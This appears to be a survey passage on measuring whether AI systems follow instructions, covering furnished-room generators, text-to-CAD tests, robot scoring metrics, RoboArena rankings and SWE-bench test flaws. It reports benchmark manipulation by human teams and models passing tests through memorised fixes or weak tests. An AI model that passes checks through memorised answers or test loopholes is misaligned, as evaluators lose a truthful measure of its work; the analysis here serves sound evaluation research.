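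### Furnished rooms

In *SceneEval*, Tam, Pun and colleagues (2025) scored rooms against lists of constraints instead of a reference design. They annotated 500 room descriptions with constraints such as "exactly one lamp to the left of a bed". A vision-language model identifies the objects and judges attributes such as colour. Geometric rules then check 13 kinds of relation between objects and 10 between objects and parts of the building. On 500 scenes, the automatic judgements of counts, attributes and both kinds of relation matched human judgements 83.5% to 94.6% of the time.

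The researchers also wrote down what people expect without saying so. Objects shouldn't intersect, hang in the air or stand outside the room, and someone should be able to reach the front of a wardrobe and walk around. They measure the last of these as:

navigability = largest connected area of free floor / total free floor

If a wardrobe cuts off 5 of 20 square metres of free floor, navigability is 75%. All six systems in the study scored at least 98.9%, so the measure barely distinguished between them. A room so full that only one small patch of floor is free would still score 100%.

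LayoutGPT had the fewest colliding objects and the highest navigability of the six systems because it put 72% of its objects outside the room, where they didn't obstruct the space inside.

Ying and colleagues went on to test whether rooms work in use. They took 30 of the descriptions, had GPT-5.6 propose 203 tasks such as opening a fridge or pushing a table, and ran the tasks in a physics simulator on rooms from 12 systems. Seven systems completed none, because their rooms don't support simulation. These are the other five:

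| System | Collision rate | Stable at rest | Tasks completed | Objects disturbed by a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.4% | 98.3% | 11.5% | 1.1% |
| Holodeck | 14.9% | 51.4% | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| SceneSmith | 9.3% | 77.0% | 27.4% | 4.4% |
| Codex | 3.0% | 97.5% | 27.8% | 6.9% |
| Claude Code | 0.8% | 94.8% | 36.9% | 12.5% |

SAGE's rooms were the most orderly at rest and the least usable. Claude Code's rooms were the most usable, but carrying out tasks in them disturbed the most objects. In one room, pushing a chair knocked two books off a table.

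The simulator could not start 1,534 of the 2,436 task-room combinations because the room lacked the required object or a moving part. The seven systems without simulation must account for 1,421 of these. In the other five systems' rooms, about 89% of the tasks could start, but most of those failed. SceneSmith's and Codex's fridge doors opened by less than half a degree, and the task required 60 degrees.

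Whether these are failures to follow the instruction depends on what the room is for. The descriptions include a fridge but don't specify that its door must open. Someone training robots in the room needs the door to move, but someone choosing furniture from a picture may not care.

### Parts from computer-aided design

In text-to-CAD generation, a model writes a program that builds a solid part in computer-aided design software. Two common measures compare the part with a reference:

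intersection over union = volume inside both parts / volume inside at least one

Chamfer distance = mean distance from points on one surface to the nearest point on the other, added up for both directions

Both measures are insensitive to small features. Suppose a plate measures 100 × 100 × 20 mm and needs a 10 mm hole through it. The hole removes about 1,571 of the plate's 200,000 cubic millimetres. If the program puts the hole in the wrong place, with no overlap with the correct position, the intersection of the two shapes is about 196,858 cubic millimetres and their union is 200,000. Intersection over union is therefore 0.984, close to the maximum of 1, even though a bolt can't go through the plate where it needs to.

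*DrawScore* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the outlines of parts in three engineering views. Halving a local error in every direction cuts its weight to about an eighth in the two common measures, but only to about half in DrawScore. Among 1,188 parts from existing agents, 18.9% of those with an intersection over union of at least 0.95 scored below 0.95 on the drawings, while only 1.2% showed the reverse. Some of this imbalance arises because the drawing score is stricter at the same threshold. DrawScore still needs a reference, but when the user supplies an engineering drawing as the instruction, that drawing can serve as the reference.

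*CAD-WAM* (2026) notes that published shape distances aren't comparable, because papers scale the shapes differently and sample different numbers of points. For products with several pieces, *ASSEMCAD* (2026) points out that Chamfer distance doesn't account for which piece each point belongs to or how the pieces touch and move. A box with its lid fused shut could therefore match one that opens.

Direct measurement avoids much of this. *CADEngBench* (2026) first checks that the program produces a valid solid, then measures the solid's overall dimensions and the number, diameter, depth and position of its holes. If it can't measure a requirement, it reports the requirement as unscorable instead of passing it.

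Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, turned the requirements into 5,937 small programs that inspect the finished part, much as software tests inspect a program's output. The benchmark has 200 designs, each with a short prompt and a detailed one that gives dimensions. A language model wrote the tests from the prompt alone, then revised them until they accepted a correct part and rejected deliberately broken versions, or until it had used up four rounds. On the detailed prompts, the results included:

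| System | Programs that ran | Requirements met | Parts meeting every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2CAD, trained on synthetic examples | 99.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2, correcting its own crashes | 100% | 83.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, correcting its own crashes | 100% | 87.4% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, also writing and running its own tests | 100% | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Newer models have since replaced these, but Text2CAD's row remains a good warning against reporting only the share of programs that run.

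Five experts also judged 125 of the parts. The share of requirements each part met separated accepted from rejected parts with an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.674 for Chamfer distance and 0.59 for a CLIP-based score. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, so no scorer could have matched them all.

The tests accept some broken parts and reject some correct ones. On broken parts made by a different model and not used in the revisions, they caught 73.0% for short prompts and 78.7% for detailed ones, so they falsely accepted more than a fifth. False rejections are harder to estimate because the only correct parts used in the revisions were the reference design and copies of it that the researchers had moved, turned or resized. A test that requires an arbitrary feature of that design would remain after every round of revision, and would then reject a different part that follows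 the prompt just as well.

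## Scoring what a robot did

A misplaced hole stays in a machine part for as long as anyone wants to measure it. A robot's movement is over in seconds, and the scene it leaves behind may not show how it got there. The scorer therefore has to decide what to record during the run, and each measure hides something:

| Measure | What the scorer checks | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Final success | The goal holds at the end | Habit, luck and damage along the way |
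| Contact | The gripper touches the named object | What the robot then does with it |
| Stages completed | How many steps of the task are done | Whether the remaining step was the one that mattered |
| Path | The robot follows the described route | Whether another route would have been just as good |
| Side effects | Nothing else moves, breaks or spills | Whether the robot did anything useful |

### One scene, four runs

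Suppose a robot has learned to put a can of soup in a basket, and the scene also contains butter and a carton of milk. A tester runs the robot four times and divides the task into four stages: touch the named object, lift it, carry it to the basket and release it inside.

| Instruction | What the robot does | Contact | Stages | Success | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butter in the basket | Closes on the butter, which slips out | Yes | 1 of 4 | No | None |
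| Butter in the basket | Puts the soup in the basket | No | 0 of 4 | No | Soup moved |
| Butter in the basket | Puts the butter in, knocks over the milk | Yes | 4 of 4 | Yes | Milk spilled |
| Soup in the basket | Puts the soup in the basket | Yes | 4 of 4 | Yes | None |

The first two runs get the same failing score if only final success counts, although they failed for different reasons. In one, the robot went for the right object, the butter, but dropped it, so it needs a better grip. In the other, it handled the soup well but ignored the instruction. The last run looks perfect on every measure, but this robot does the same thing out of habit, so testers still need to swap the instruction to check whether the robot follows it.

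A Chinese news report from October 2026, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, describes a general-purpose language model controlling a simulated robot. The model recognised the pot it had to lift but gripped it awkwardly. When the prompt told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. In another test, GPT-6 Astra had to put a block in a box. It succeeded in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without one. In both failures, it picked up the block but then kept repeating the same placing movement. Scoring each stage separately would show that the fault was in the placing, which a 50% success rate does not reveal.

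Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, scored success, time to success and instruction following separately on a real two-armed robot. Recurring failures included near-miss grasps and objects released too early, neither of which means that the robot misunderstood the instruction.

Stage scores also help compare weak systems. On one set of 420 runs in RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA, π0 completed 6.4% of the tasks but had a partial score of 18.8, and π0-FAST completed 23.3% with a partial score of 36.7. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, for a competition in simulated household tasks, ranks entries by the fraction of sub-goals they complete and also lists full success. When a task has several acceptable end states, the score uses the one the robot came closest to.

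Scoring by sub-goals can give a robot credit for steps it would have done anyway. If the instruction is "put the butter in the basket and close the lid", a robot that puts the soup in and closes the lid has completed one of two sub-goals, so it scores 50% even though the wrong item is in the basket.

Side effects are easiest to measure in a simulator, which stores the position of every object at every moment. A simple score is the largest distance that any object not covered by the instruction moved during the run. Some movement is unavoidable, since a robot can't take a cup from under a plate without moving the plate, so the score needs a baseline, and a person's run is a sensible one. *RoboDojo* already has expert operators carry out its real-world tasks by remote control with the same equipment, but it uses their runs as a reference for success rather than for side effects.

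### Reaching the goal by the wrong route

Researchers on language-guided navigation faced a similar problem earlier. Their robots and simulated agents follow directions such as "go past the sofa, through the kitchen and stop at the stairs". A run usually counts as successful if it ends within 3 metres of the goal. Another common measure, success weighted by path length (SPL), also penalises detours:

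SPL = mean of success × (shortest path length / length of the path taken)

Neither success nor SPL takes the described route into account. Suppose the directions lead around a square block, 10 metres east and then 10 metres north, but the robot goes north first and then east. It still reaches the goal in 20 metres, the shortest distance, so it gets full marks on both measures.

Two measures from 2019 address this. *Masked Path Modeling for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) credits Jain and colleagues with the first, coverage weighted by length score. This measure multiplies a score for how much of the reference path the robot covered by a score for the length of its route (*Vision-and-Language Navigation*, 2022). Coverage doesn't depend on order, so the robot gets the same coverage score whether it passes the sofa before or after the kitchen.

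*General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (2019) keeps the order. Dynamic time warping (DTW) pairs points on the robot's path with points on the reference path, moving forwards along both and skipping none. Of all such pairings, it takes the one with the smallest total distance between paired points. The normalized version turns that total into a score between 0 and 1:

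nDTW = exp(−DTW / (number of reference points × distance threshold))

Suppose a straight reference path has 5 points and the threshold is 3 metres. A robot that starts and ends on the path but passes the three middle points 2 metres to one side has a total deviation of 6 metres. Dividing this by the number of points times the threshold (5 × 3) gives 0.4, so the score is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. For the robot that went the wrong way round the block, with a point every 5 metres on each route, the smallest total deviation is 28.3 metres and the score is 0.15.

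A stricter version, sDTW, multiplies nDTW by success, so a run that ends too far from the goal scores 0. According to *BabyWalk* (2020), sDTW best matches human preferences. It is less useful for diagnosis, because a robot that takes every turn correctly but stops 4 metres short gets the same 0 as one that never leaves the first room.

Recent papers differ in whether they measure path fidelity. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) scores its agents on path length, distance from the goal, success within 3 metres and SPL. SPL is the main measure, and none of the metrics covers path fidelity. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) includes nDTW and sDTW among its metrics.

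The right metric depends on the instruction. "Go to the kitchen" leaves the route open, so a path score would penalise a sensible route for differing from the reference, just as comparison with a reference design penalises a valid page layout. But if the instruction describes the route, success and success weighted by path length (SPL) leave most of it unscored.

### Judging success from video

Outside a simulator, the scorer often has only video of the attempt. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a vision-language model, RoboJev-27B, to estimate the probability that a robot carried out its instruction. The model receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and, where available, the last frame from each other camera. Chen trained it on 52,598 recorded attempts, including demonstrations, real failures and simulated runs.

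Chen reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes that the scorer passes and the share of failures that it rejects. Guessing would get 50%. The first column of results covers 268 new recordings of the SO-101, a robot arm that also appears in the training data, and the second covers 459 recordings from other labs and robots:

| Scorer | Input | SO-101 | Unseen labs and robots |
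|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 frames, plus final views if available | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model it started from | Same | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Robometer-4B | Whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% |

Training on robot videos added 7 points on the familiar arm and nothing elsewhere. Some of the SO-101 test runs shared a physical setting with the training runs, so a developer with a different robot should expect a result closer to 78% than 95%. On the unseen recordings, RoboJev often gave probabilities below the actual success rate, which leads to successful runs being rejected. Labelling some local runs by hand and choosing a new cut-off should recover part of the loss.

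Earlier frames matter as well as the last one. RoboJev's AUROC on the unseen recordings was 0.776 with only final frames, compared with 0.890 for the released version. Even ten frames can miss a brief spill or a bump against another object, so this kind of scorer is a poor check for side effects.

Some videos don't show whether the robot succeeded. Chen had a person label 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and 65 were too unclear to call a success or a failure. RoboJev was right on 126 of the other 135, or 93.3%, but that figure leaves out the unclear videos. A scorer for arbitrary footage needs a third verdict, "can't tell", and someone has to look at those runs again or film them from a better angle.

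### Estimating progress and comparing attempts

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show when an attempt went wrong. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to estimate the task's progress at every frame of a video, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also predicts which of two videos shows the task done better.

The comparisons make it possible to train on failed attempts. In a successful demonstration, elapsed time is a reasonable stand-in for progress, so frame 4 of 8 gets a target of 0.5. A failed attempt has no obvious label, because the robot may have got halfway and then undone its work, but it is easy to tell that the demonstration was better. The researchers also paired videos with the instruction for a different task and set the target to zero. They also played stretches of video backwards to imitate work coming undone. Their training set contains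 more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people.

To test the model, they had it rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, and measured the result with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Robometer scored 0.64, and the best version of a rival model, RoboReward, scored 0.50. Without ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs were in the right order. Liang and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method left out:

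| Training | Progress rises with time in successful videos | Ranking of good and bad attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress targets only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first column of results shows the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time, a common test of progress models. This correlation barely changes, while the ability to rank attempts doubles. A model can therefore do very well on successful videos and still be bad at recognising failure.

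In one of the researchers' examples, a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's estimate falls sharply at the drop, while RoboReward's stays high. RoboReward also often gave the full score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object, an error that a scorer of instruction following needs to catch.

Robometer did much worse in Chen's yes-or-no test above. Its AUROC on the unseen recordings was a respectable 0.818, so it often scored successes higher than failures, but the standard cut-off of 0.5 was evidently wrong for it. At least until someone adjusts the cut-off, Robometer is better suited to comparing attempts than to judging whether a single attempt succeeded.

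### When progress should fall

A robot's progress is hard to judge from a single picture. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress depends on what has happened before. For example, a robot holding a bottle above a table may be about to scan the bottle or may have just finished.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a benchmark with 3,156 recordings of a real robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping the object or closing its gripper on nothing, and then recovers. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the exact frames in which something was going wrong.

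The researchers turn these marks into a progress target that rises through each stage and falls during a mistake. Suppose the target has reached 0.35 and is rising by 0.0025 per frame when the robot drops a bottle. If the mistake lasts 20 frames, the target falls at the same rate to 0.30, then rises faster so that it still reaches the planned value at the end of the stage.

Testing a progress model by its correlation with time can penalize it for correctly reporting setbacks. Suppose a robot's true progress at five moments is 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 1.0, with the decrease at the fourth caused by a dropped bottle. A perfect model would report those values and get a rank correlation with time of 0.7, while a model that ignored the video and counted seconds would get 1.0. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the predictions with their own targets, which include decreases in progress.

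They also trained a model, REMORA, that keeps a running memory of what the cameras have shown. When several progress values seem plausible, it chooses the one nearest its previous estimate. The most informative comparison is on the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain a mistake, against one of 196 on the parcel task:

| Model, bottle task | Average error | Rank correlation with the target |
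|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| REMORA without the nearest-value rule | 0.060 | 0.870 |
| SARM, an earlier model | 0.035 | 0.978 |

REMORA's estimates were much smoother than SARM's, but its average error was only slightly lower and its ordering was worse. These averages also depend little on the mistakes, which take up about 3% of the annotated frames in the bottle recordings. A separate score for those frames would better test whether a model detects a drop.

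How far the target falls depends on how long a mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes, so a quick drop that sends the robot back to the beginning lowers it less than a long fumble does. Because every recording ends in success, ReSTEP also can't show how a model behaves when the robot never recovers.

### Simulators and real trials

In a simulator, a goal check can be a few lines of code that test whether the butter is inside the basket and the gripper is open. It gives the same result every time and needs no camera. But it covers only what its writer included, so a run that crushes the butter will pass unless someone has added a check for that. A bigger problem is that a robot that does well in simulation may not do well on a real table.

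There is fairly encouraging evidence that simulators rank models in much the same order as real trials do. Several groups have compared their simulators with RoboArena, a ranking based on real trials, and NVIDIA reports a strong correlation for RoboLab. *MESA* (2026) found broadly the same order as RoboArena in its single-arm tests, with one pair of models swapped. But MESA had retrained the models on its own simulated data, and the versions trained on real robots succeeded too rarely in its simulator to rank. The agreement is therefore between training methods, and doesn't show that the same trained model behaves alike in simulation and on a real robot.

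*RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the simulator with a model that predicts the next camera image from the robot's movement. The model starts from the opening images of real RoboArena trials, and GPT-4o judges the predicted result. For eight robot models, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real ranking.

A correlation that high can depend on one or two very weak models that any test would rank last. *AnyRank* (2026) found this with seven RoboArena models and a different image-predicting simulator, Ctrl-World. The overall correlation was high when it included a model called PG-Bin, but the simulator was little help in ranking the other six. Twenty real trials per model, set aside for this comparison, were no more helpful. Simulation is therefore more reliable for identifying bad models than for choosing between good ones.

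Fixed real-world benchmarks avoid the question by running the robot. *RoboDojo* (2026) uses 18 real tasks on three types of robot, with ten trials per task, so each model needs 180 trials, with the scene reset each time. Slow models add time and expense. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on the real robots of RoboDojo-RC, the best general-purpose language model completes only 10% of the hardest tasks. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about half an hour and costs $115 in model use, so a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $12.

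### RoboArena's paired trials

A fixed set of tasks covers little of what a general-purpose robot may have to do. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the people running the trials choose the tasks. Each evaluator uses the same type of robot arm, arranges a scene and writes an instruction. A server assigns two models at random without naming them, and the evaluator runs one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then gives each model a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

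A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every robot model a strength. For models A and B with strengths *a* and *b*:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, their strengths differ by about 1.1. If B beats C equally often, A should beat C 90% of the time, even if the two were never compared directly. Atreya and colleagues extended the formula to allow for differences between tasks, because a task that is trivial for both models reveals little about either.

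RoboArena tested seven models at seven universities through 612 pairwise comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluators also ran the other five models on the same task, which brought the total to 4,284 runs and produced a full ranking. About 100 comparisons were enough to approximate that ranking well. A conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per model matched it less closely, but the full ranking was based on RoboArena's own tasks, which gave RoboArena an advantage.

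The preferences reflect more than faithfulness. Evaluators decide for themselves what "better" means, and they regularly gave two models the same progress score but preferred the one that moved more quickly or confidently. For measuring instruction following, the progress scores and written explanations are more useful than the overall rank.

RoboArena had since grown to 3,883 sessions and 10,783 runs by July 17, 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). In early June, the Chinese company Spirit AI said that its model had reached the top of the ranking (Feng, 2026, *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking*). Less than two weeks later, Pertsch reported in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (2026) that the organisers had found some evidence of manipulation and taken steps against it.

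*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered as evaluators and often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. Unfinished comparisons can distort a ranking even when the models are anonymous, if evaluators recognise their own model's behaviour. For example, if a model would win 50 of 100 comparisons but its makers abandon 25 that it is losing, its win rate rises from 50% to 67%. The leaderboard now flags models with few comparisons, and Spirit's model was among them.

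The June ranking is also out of date. Playground's index combines many robot benchmarks, and by late November nine of its ten highest-ranked models were less than three months old. The top two were GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### What each method costs

| Method | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Goal check in a simulator | Computing time, once someone has built the scene | Swapped instructions and side effects |
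| Image-predicting simulator | 100 GPU-hours for eight models in *RoboWorld* | Weeding out weak models |
| Video judge | About $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts in *RoboJev*, excluding video processing | Sorting large numbers of recordings |
| Fixed real trials | 180 runs per model in *RoboDojo* | Checking particular jobs on a particular robot |
| RoboArena | One comparison run for others for each one received | Ranking general models across varied tasks |

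At the $2.69 per GPU-hour that Chen assumes, RoboWorld's 100 hours would cost about $270, far less than paying people to run thousands of real trials.

RoboArena is poorly suited to testing whether a robot follows its instructions, because evaluators change the scene, the task and the wording at the same time. Atreya and colleagues recommend smaller controlled tests to isolate one factor. A developer can run hundreds of swapped instructions in a simulator that records contact and side effects exactly. They can then repeat a few dozen on the real arm while a person watches for spills and bumps that a video judge would miss.

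## Testing whether a program does what was asked

A program test needs an input and an expected result. Most benchmarks for changes to real software take both from the project's developers, who wrote them for a different purpose.

### Grading a repository task

SWE-bench, which set the pattern for these benchmarks, builds its tasks from problems that the developers of public software projects have already fixed. Each task has four parts:

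- an issue description, usually a bug report or a request for a feature
- a reference fix, which is the change the developers made
- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old program and pass after the reference fix
- pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after it and check that the rest of the program still works

The agent receives the issue and the program as it was before the fix, and returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The scorer applies the patch and runs both groups of tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The agent never sees these tests, so it can't simply write code to fit them.

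Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that the tests come from the same change as the reference fix, and that developers wrote most of them to confirm that fix works. Nobody designed them to reject every wrong patch or accept every right one, so they can be incomplete or unsound, like any other specification.

### A test that is wrong in both directions

Suppose a note-taking program finds notes by tag, and a user writes: "Searching for Tea doesn't find my notes tagged tea. Please make the search ignore capitals." The fail-to-pass test has two notes tagged "tea", Assam and Scones, and requires a search for "Tea" to return exactly those two, in that order. The reference fix converts the search word and the tags to lower case. It also happens to list the oldest note first, though the request doesn't mention order.

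| Program | What it does | Result of the search | Test | Follows the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Matches capitals exactly | Nothing | Fails | No |
| Reference fix | Converts word and tags, oldest first | Assam, Scones | Passes | Yes |
| Patch A | Converts only the search word | Assam, Scones | Passes | No |
| Patch B | Converts word and tags, newest first | Scones, Assam | Fails | Yes |

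Patch A even breaks something that used to work, because a search for "TEA" no longer finds notes tagged "TEA". Pass-to-pass tests would reveal this only if the developers had already written one with a tag in capitals.

The test needs two changes to correct both errors. Adding a third note, Oolong, tagged "TEA", makes patch A fail because it finds only two of the three notes. Ignoring the order of the results lets patch B pass.

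### Finding wrong patches that pass

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a two-stage process to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks that people had already screened for unfair tests.

The first stage looks for code that the original tests never run. A language model reads the issue, the reference fix and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then checks its own tests for requirements that only the reference fix would meet, such as an exact error message, and makes those tests more general. Next, software traces which lines in the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them. The model writes further tests for any of these lines that no test runs yet.

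Running a line doesn't show that its result is right, so the second stage uses deliberately wrong patches, called mutants. The model alters the reference fix until the program is subtly wrong but still passes the original tests. A majority of three model judgements decides whether each mutant concerns the issue and behaves differently from the reference. If a wrong mutant also passes the new tests, the model writes another test that the reference passes and the mutant fails. If a mutant behaves just like the reference but fails a new test, the model loosens that test.

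One issue concerned a QDP file reader that accepted commands only in capitals, although the format ignores case. The reference fix also accepts NO, the marker for missing data, in any mix of upper and lower case. A mutant that accepted only "NO" and "no" passed because the tests contained no other spelling. A test with "No" would make it fail.

The researchers then regraded 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. After they revised some faulty new tests, 2,184 of the patches (19.8%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The model's initial tests caught at least one bad patch in 190 tasks. The search for untested code raised that to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251.

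Bad patches can also pass the tests when a fix affects other parts of the program. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue about a function that replaces special characters in text. A second function reverses that replacement when it processes web addresses, so it had to change too. One agent changed only the first function and passed because the tests never ran the second. Li and colleagues found that in 77% of the Verified tasks, at least one altered version of the reference fix passed the original tests.

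They kept a new test only if the reference solution passed it, at least one altered version failed it, and versions rewritten without changing the behaviour still passed. Their tests lowered the resolve rates of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%, much less than the SWE-ABS tests did. They added tests to only 211 tasks, so the smaller drop could be due to stricter filtering or narrower coverage.

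### Finding right patches that fail

One Verified task is based on a request for the code checker pylint to stop keeping its data in its own folder in the user's home directory and follow a convention that puts such data under ".local/share". The hidden test instead requires the directory for cached files, so a patch that uses the location named in the request fails. None of the 30 leading submissions resolved the task.

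A patch may fail because it is wrong or because the test is too strict, so Aggarwal and Hu began by examining the text of each task. They gave two language models the issue and the tests, without the reference fix, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only when both models answered no. On 206 tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks, and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also covers Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

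They then had a model loosen the flagged Verified tests. A loosened version counted only if the unfixed program still failed it, the reference fix passed it, and patches that had resolved the task before still resolved it. Of 2,186 old patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

Some of those patches are probably wrong, because a weaker test passes more wrong patches as well as more right ones. As a control, the researchers forced the model to loosen tests in 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the previously failed patches then passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and the ones the researchers read from these tasks usually missed a case related to the reported one. The loosened pylint test has a similar weakness, since it would accept a temporary folder that the issue gives no reason to use. The model that loosened the tests was also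 one of the two judges, so its edits aren't an independent check on the flags.

Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add between 33 and 60 resolved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions. These figures are upper limits on how many correct patches the strict tests rejected per submission.

Yu and colleagues found the same fault in new tests meant to fix the opposite one. Checking by hand, they found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required something specific to the reference fix. In one task, the issue reported that the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed certain data. The reference fix happened to shorten the display to 42 characters, and a new test rejected anything longer. The model had already reviewed its tests for such details but evidently missed some. The researchers corrected the 53 tasks before their final count. Leaving those tasks out entirely reduces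 the number of rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, so nearly a quarter of the rejections come from tasks whose tests needed correction by hand.

These two errors affect scores in opposite directions but don't cancel out. The SWE-ABS tests lower the average score by 14.6 percentage points, while the loosened tests would raise a typical score by 9. If both figures are right, a score of 75% would fall only to about 69%, but nearly a quarter of the individual verdicts would change. Developers who study failures or train on the results depend on those verdicts.

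### Rechecking the labels

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used the SWE-ABS tests to label 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites, 60 as wrong and 30 as correct. After three Claude models reviewed the patches, the researchers rechecked every label against seven written rules. The rules covered whether the failing test checks something the issue requires and whether the patch behaves like the official fix. Language models applied the rules, each of the three researchers checked 30 patches, and Shen made the final decisions.

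Eleven labels changed. Eight patches went from "wrong" to "correct", seven because the test checked a detail such as a helper function's name or the wording of a message, and one because the test was broken. Three went from "correct" to "wrong" because they failed to handle some input that the official fix handled but no test used.

Even the corrected labels partly measure agreement with the official fix. A patch can behave differently from that fix in ways the issue never mentioned. A language model judged whether the issue required the tested behaviour for each of the 52 remaining wrong patches that failed a test. The answer was yes for 6, no for 32 and unclear for 14. These judgements came from one model after the main results were known, and no person repeated them. If they are roughly right, the 19.8% from SWE-ABS is closer to the share of patches that behave differently from the official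 fix than to the share that fail to do what the issue asked.

The main example in *SWE-ABS* shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. The issue asks Django to pass the database password to another program in a new way. Twenty-five patches failed the new test because they didn't convert the password to text, which matters only if someone has entered it as a number. A careful developer might well add the conversion, but the issue doesn't mention it.

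The AI reviewers accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong patches at every effort setting, so they are a weak substitute for tests. But of the 290 times they accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the tested defect in 111. In some of these cases, it may have judged that the issue didn't require the tested behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort accepted 17 of the 32 patches where the issue didn't require that behaviour, and 1 of the 6 where it did.

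### What became of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and its scores became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. One reason was that some tests were too strict. OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve, and in at least 59.4% of them the tests rejected working solutions.

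The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks and their solutions in training. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI found that three leading models of the time, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised some of the original fixes. The two faults make each other worse, because when a test requires a detail that the issue leaves out, an agent that has memorised the original fix can supply it, while an agent working only from the request has to guess.

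OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the best pass rate on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken, and stopped recommending the benchmark. Researchers still use Verified to study tests because many agents' patches for it are public, but they can no longer learn much about the newest agents from its scores.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

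In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) set out to repair the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. After two earlier rounds of fixes, they ran two audits. In the first, a language model compared each instruction with its tests and reference fix, and a person reviewed the results. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four agent setups attempted every task, and a model judged whether each failure was due to the agent or the task. This flagged 39 tasks that the first audit had missed, for a total of 200.

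One of those tasks asked for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, two setups used the folder name, "Sample.app", as instructed. The hidden test required "Sample", because the reference fix removes the ".app" ending. This kind of mismatch between test and instructions is easier to find after a capable agent has written a sensible solution and failed.

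Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours, about two per flagged task, deciding whether each flag was justified. If the tests checked a behaviour that the instruction omitted, the engineers added it to the instruction without explaining how the reference fix achieved it. They never changed a test to suit an instruction. If the tests were at fault, they set the task aside.

Each edited instruction then went to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix. This engineer wrote a solution from the instruction alone, and the edit was kept only if the solution passed the hidden tests. Of the 200 flagged tasks, 68 were repaired, 43 were left unchanged and 89 were removed. A final review of the whole set led to edits in many more tasks, mostly to the files that control which tests run. The finished benchmark has 642 tasks, 391 of them repaired.

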